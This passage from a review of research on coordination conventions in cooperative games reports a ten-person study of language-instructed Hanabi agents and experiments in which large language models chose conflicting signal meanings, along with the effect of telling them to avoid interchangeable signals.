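The best evidence on teaching comes from Hu and Sadigh, who tested their language-instructed agents with ten people. Each person played three games in random order. One was with an uninstructed agent. Another was with either the colour-based or the rank-based agent, without any explanation. Before playing with the remaining agent, the person read the instruction that had guided its training. The scores are strict, and the last column is calculated from the other two:

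| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average of the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed agent | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Reading a short description raised the average score by almost 11 points. Games in which players didn't lose all their lives had similar scores in all three conditions, so the instruction mainly helped by preventing misunderstandings that led to lost lives. People also rated the same agents as more predictable and trustworthy when they knew the instruction.

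The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only ten games. The design may also exaggerate it, since someone who had already read that one agent used colours to mean "play" might have expected the same of the next, which used ranks. But this can't explain the low score with the uninstructed agent, which used both kinds of hint.

A more important limitation is that these conventions were easy to begin with. According to Hu and Sadigh, experienced players often use colour hints for playable cards and rank hints for cards to save, and the reverse is just as reasonable. The agents also almost always played cards they knew something about. People only needed to know which of two sensible systems their partner was using. The experiment shows that a convention that is hard to guess can still be easy to learn, but no participant had to learn a code like BAD's, with its many exceptions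 and implied warnings.

### Language models and "natural" signals

Self-play agents know nothing about human language or habits, but even partners with that knowledge can choose signals that others misunderstand. Hayler and colleagues tested large language models, which have this knowledge, in nine small cooperative games. In the pet game described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose opposite meanings for the light, and each reasoned that its own choice was the normal one. Mixed pairs of models averaged well below the 5 points they could have had by removing the barrier.

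Some models didn't use the light as a signal. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, switched it on no matter which pet it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the light.

The researchers then told the models that their partner was an identical copy, so a model that consistently treated one signal as natural could have used it safely. GPT-5.2 had previously removed the barrier about 75% of the time, but now did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it always switched on the light, behaving as if there were an obvious convention when it did not have one.

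Models that wrote complete strategies as computer programs often matched the words in alphabetical order, putting "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which gave the opposite code. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. In German, "dog" (*Hund*) comes before "cat" (*Katze*).

More capable models did not reliably do better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy, while several much larger ones did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often when they reasoned longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

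The same problem appeared when the models played a reduced version of Hanabi. Knowing a human convention hurt their play when only one partner applied it. In a common failure, the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card would eventually be playable, which is a standard convention among experienced human players, but the player giving the hint was not following it.

Describing the conventions to a language model helps somewhat. In the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 points with the two-player human proxies. With a description of the H-Group conventions, it averaged 9.91, but it still scored zero in at least half of its 100 games. With three players, the description made almost no difference (14.38 and 14.62).

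Hayler and colleagues had more success with a general principle than with a particular code. They told all the models to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace, which is roughly colour shuffling put into words. In the pet game, mixed pairs then consistently removed the barrier and earned their 5 points. The principle reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

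It also made the models too cautious. In games that gave them time to establish a signal as they played, they kept choosing the safe option. The researchers expect off-belief learning to have the same weakness, because an agent that interprets its partner's past moves as random will ignore a convention the two have just formed.
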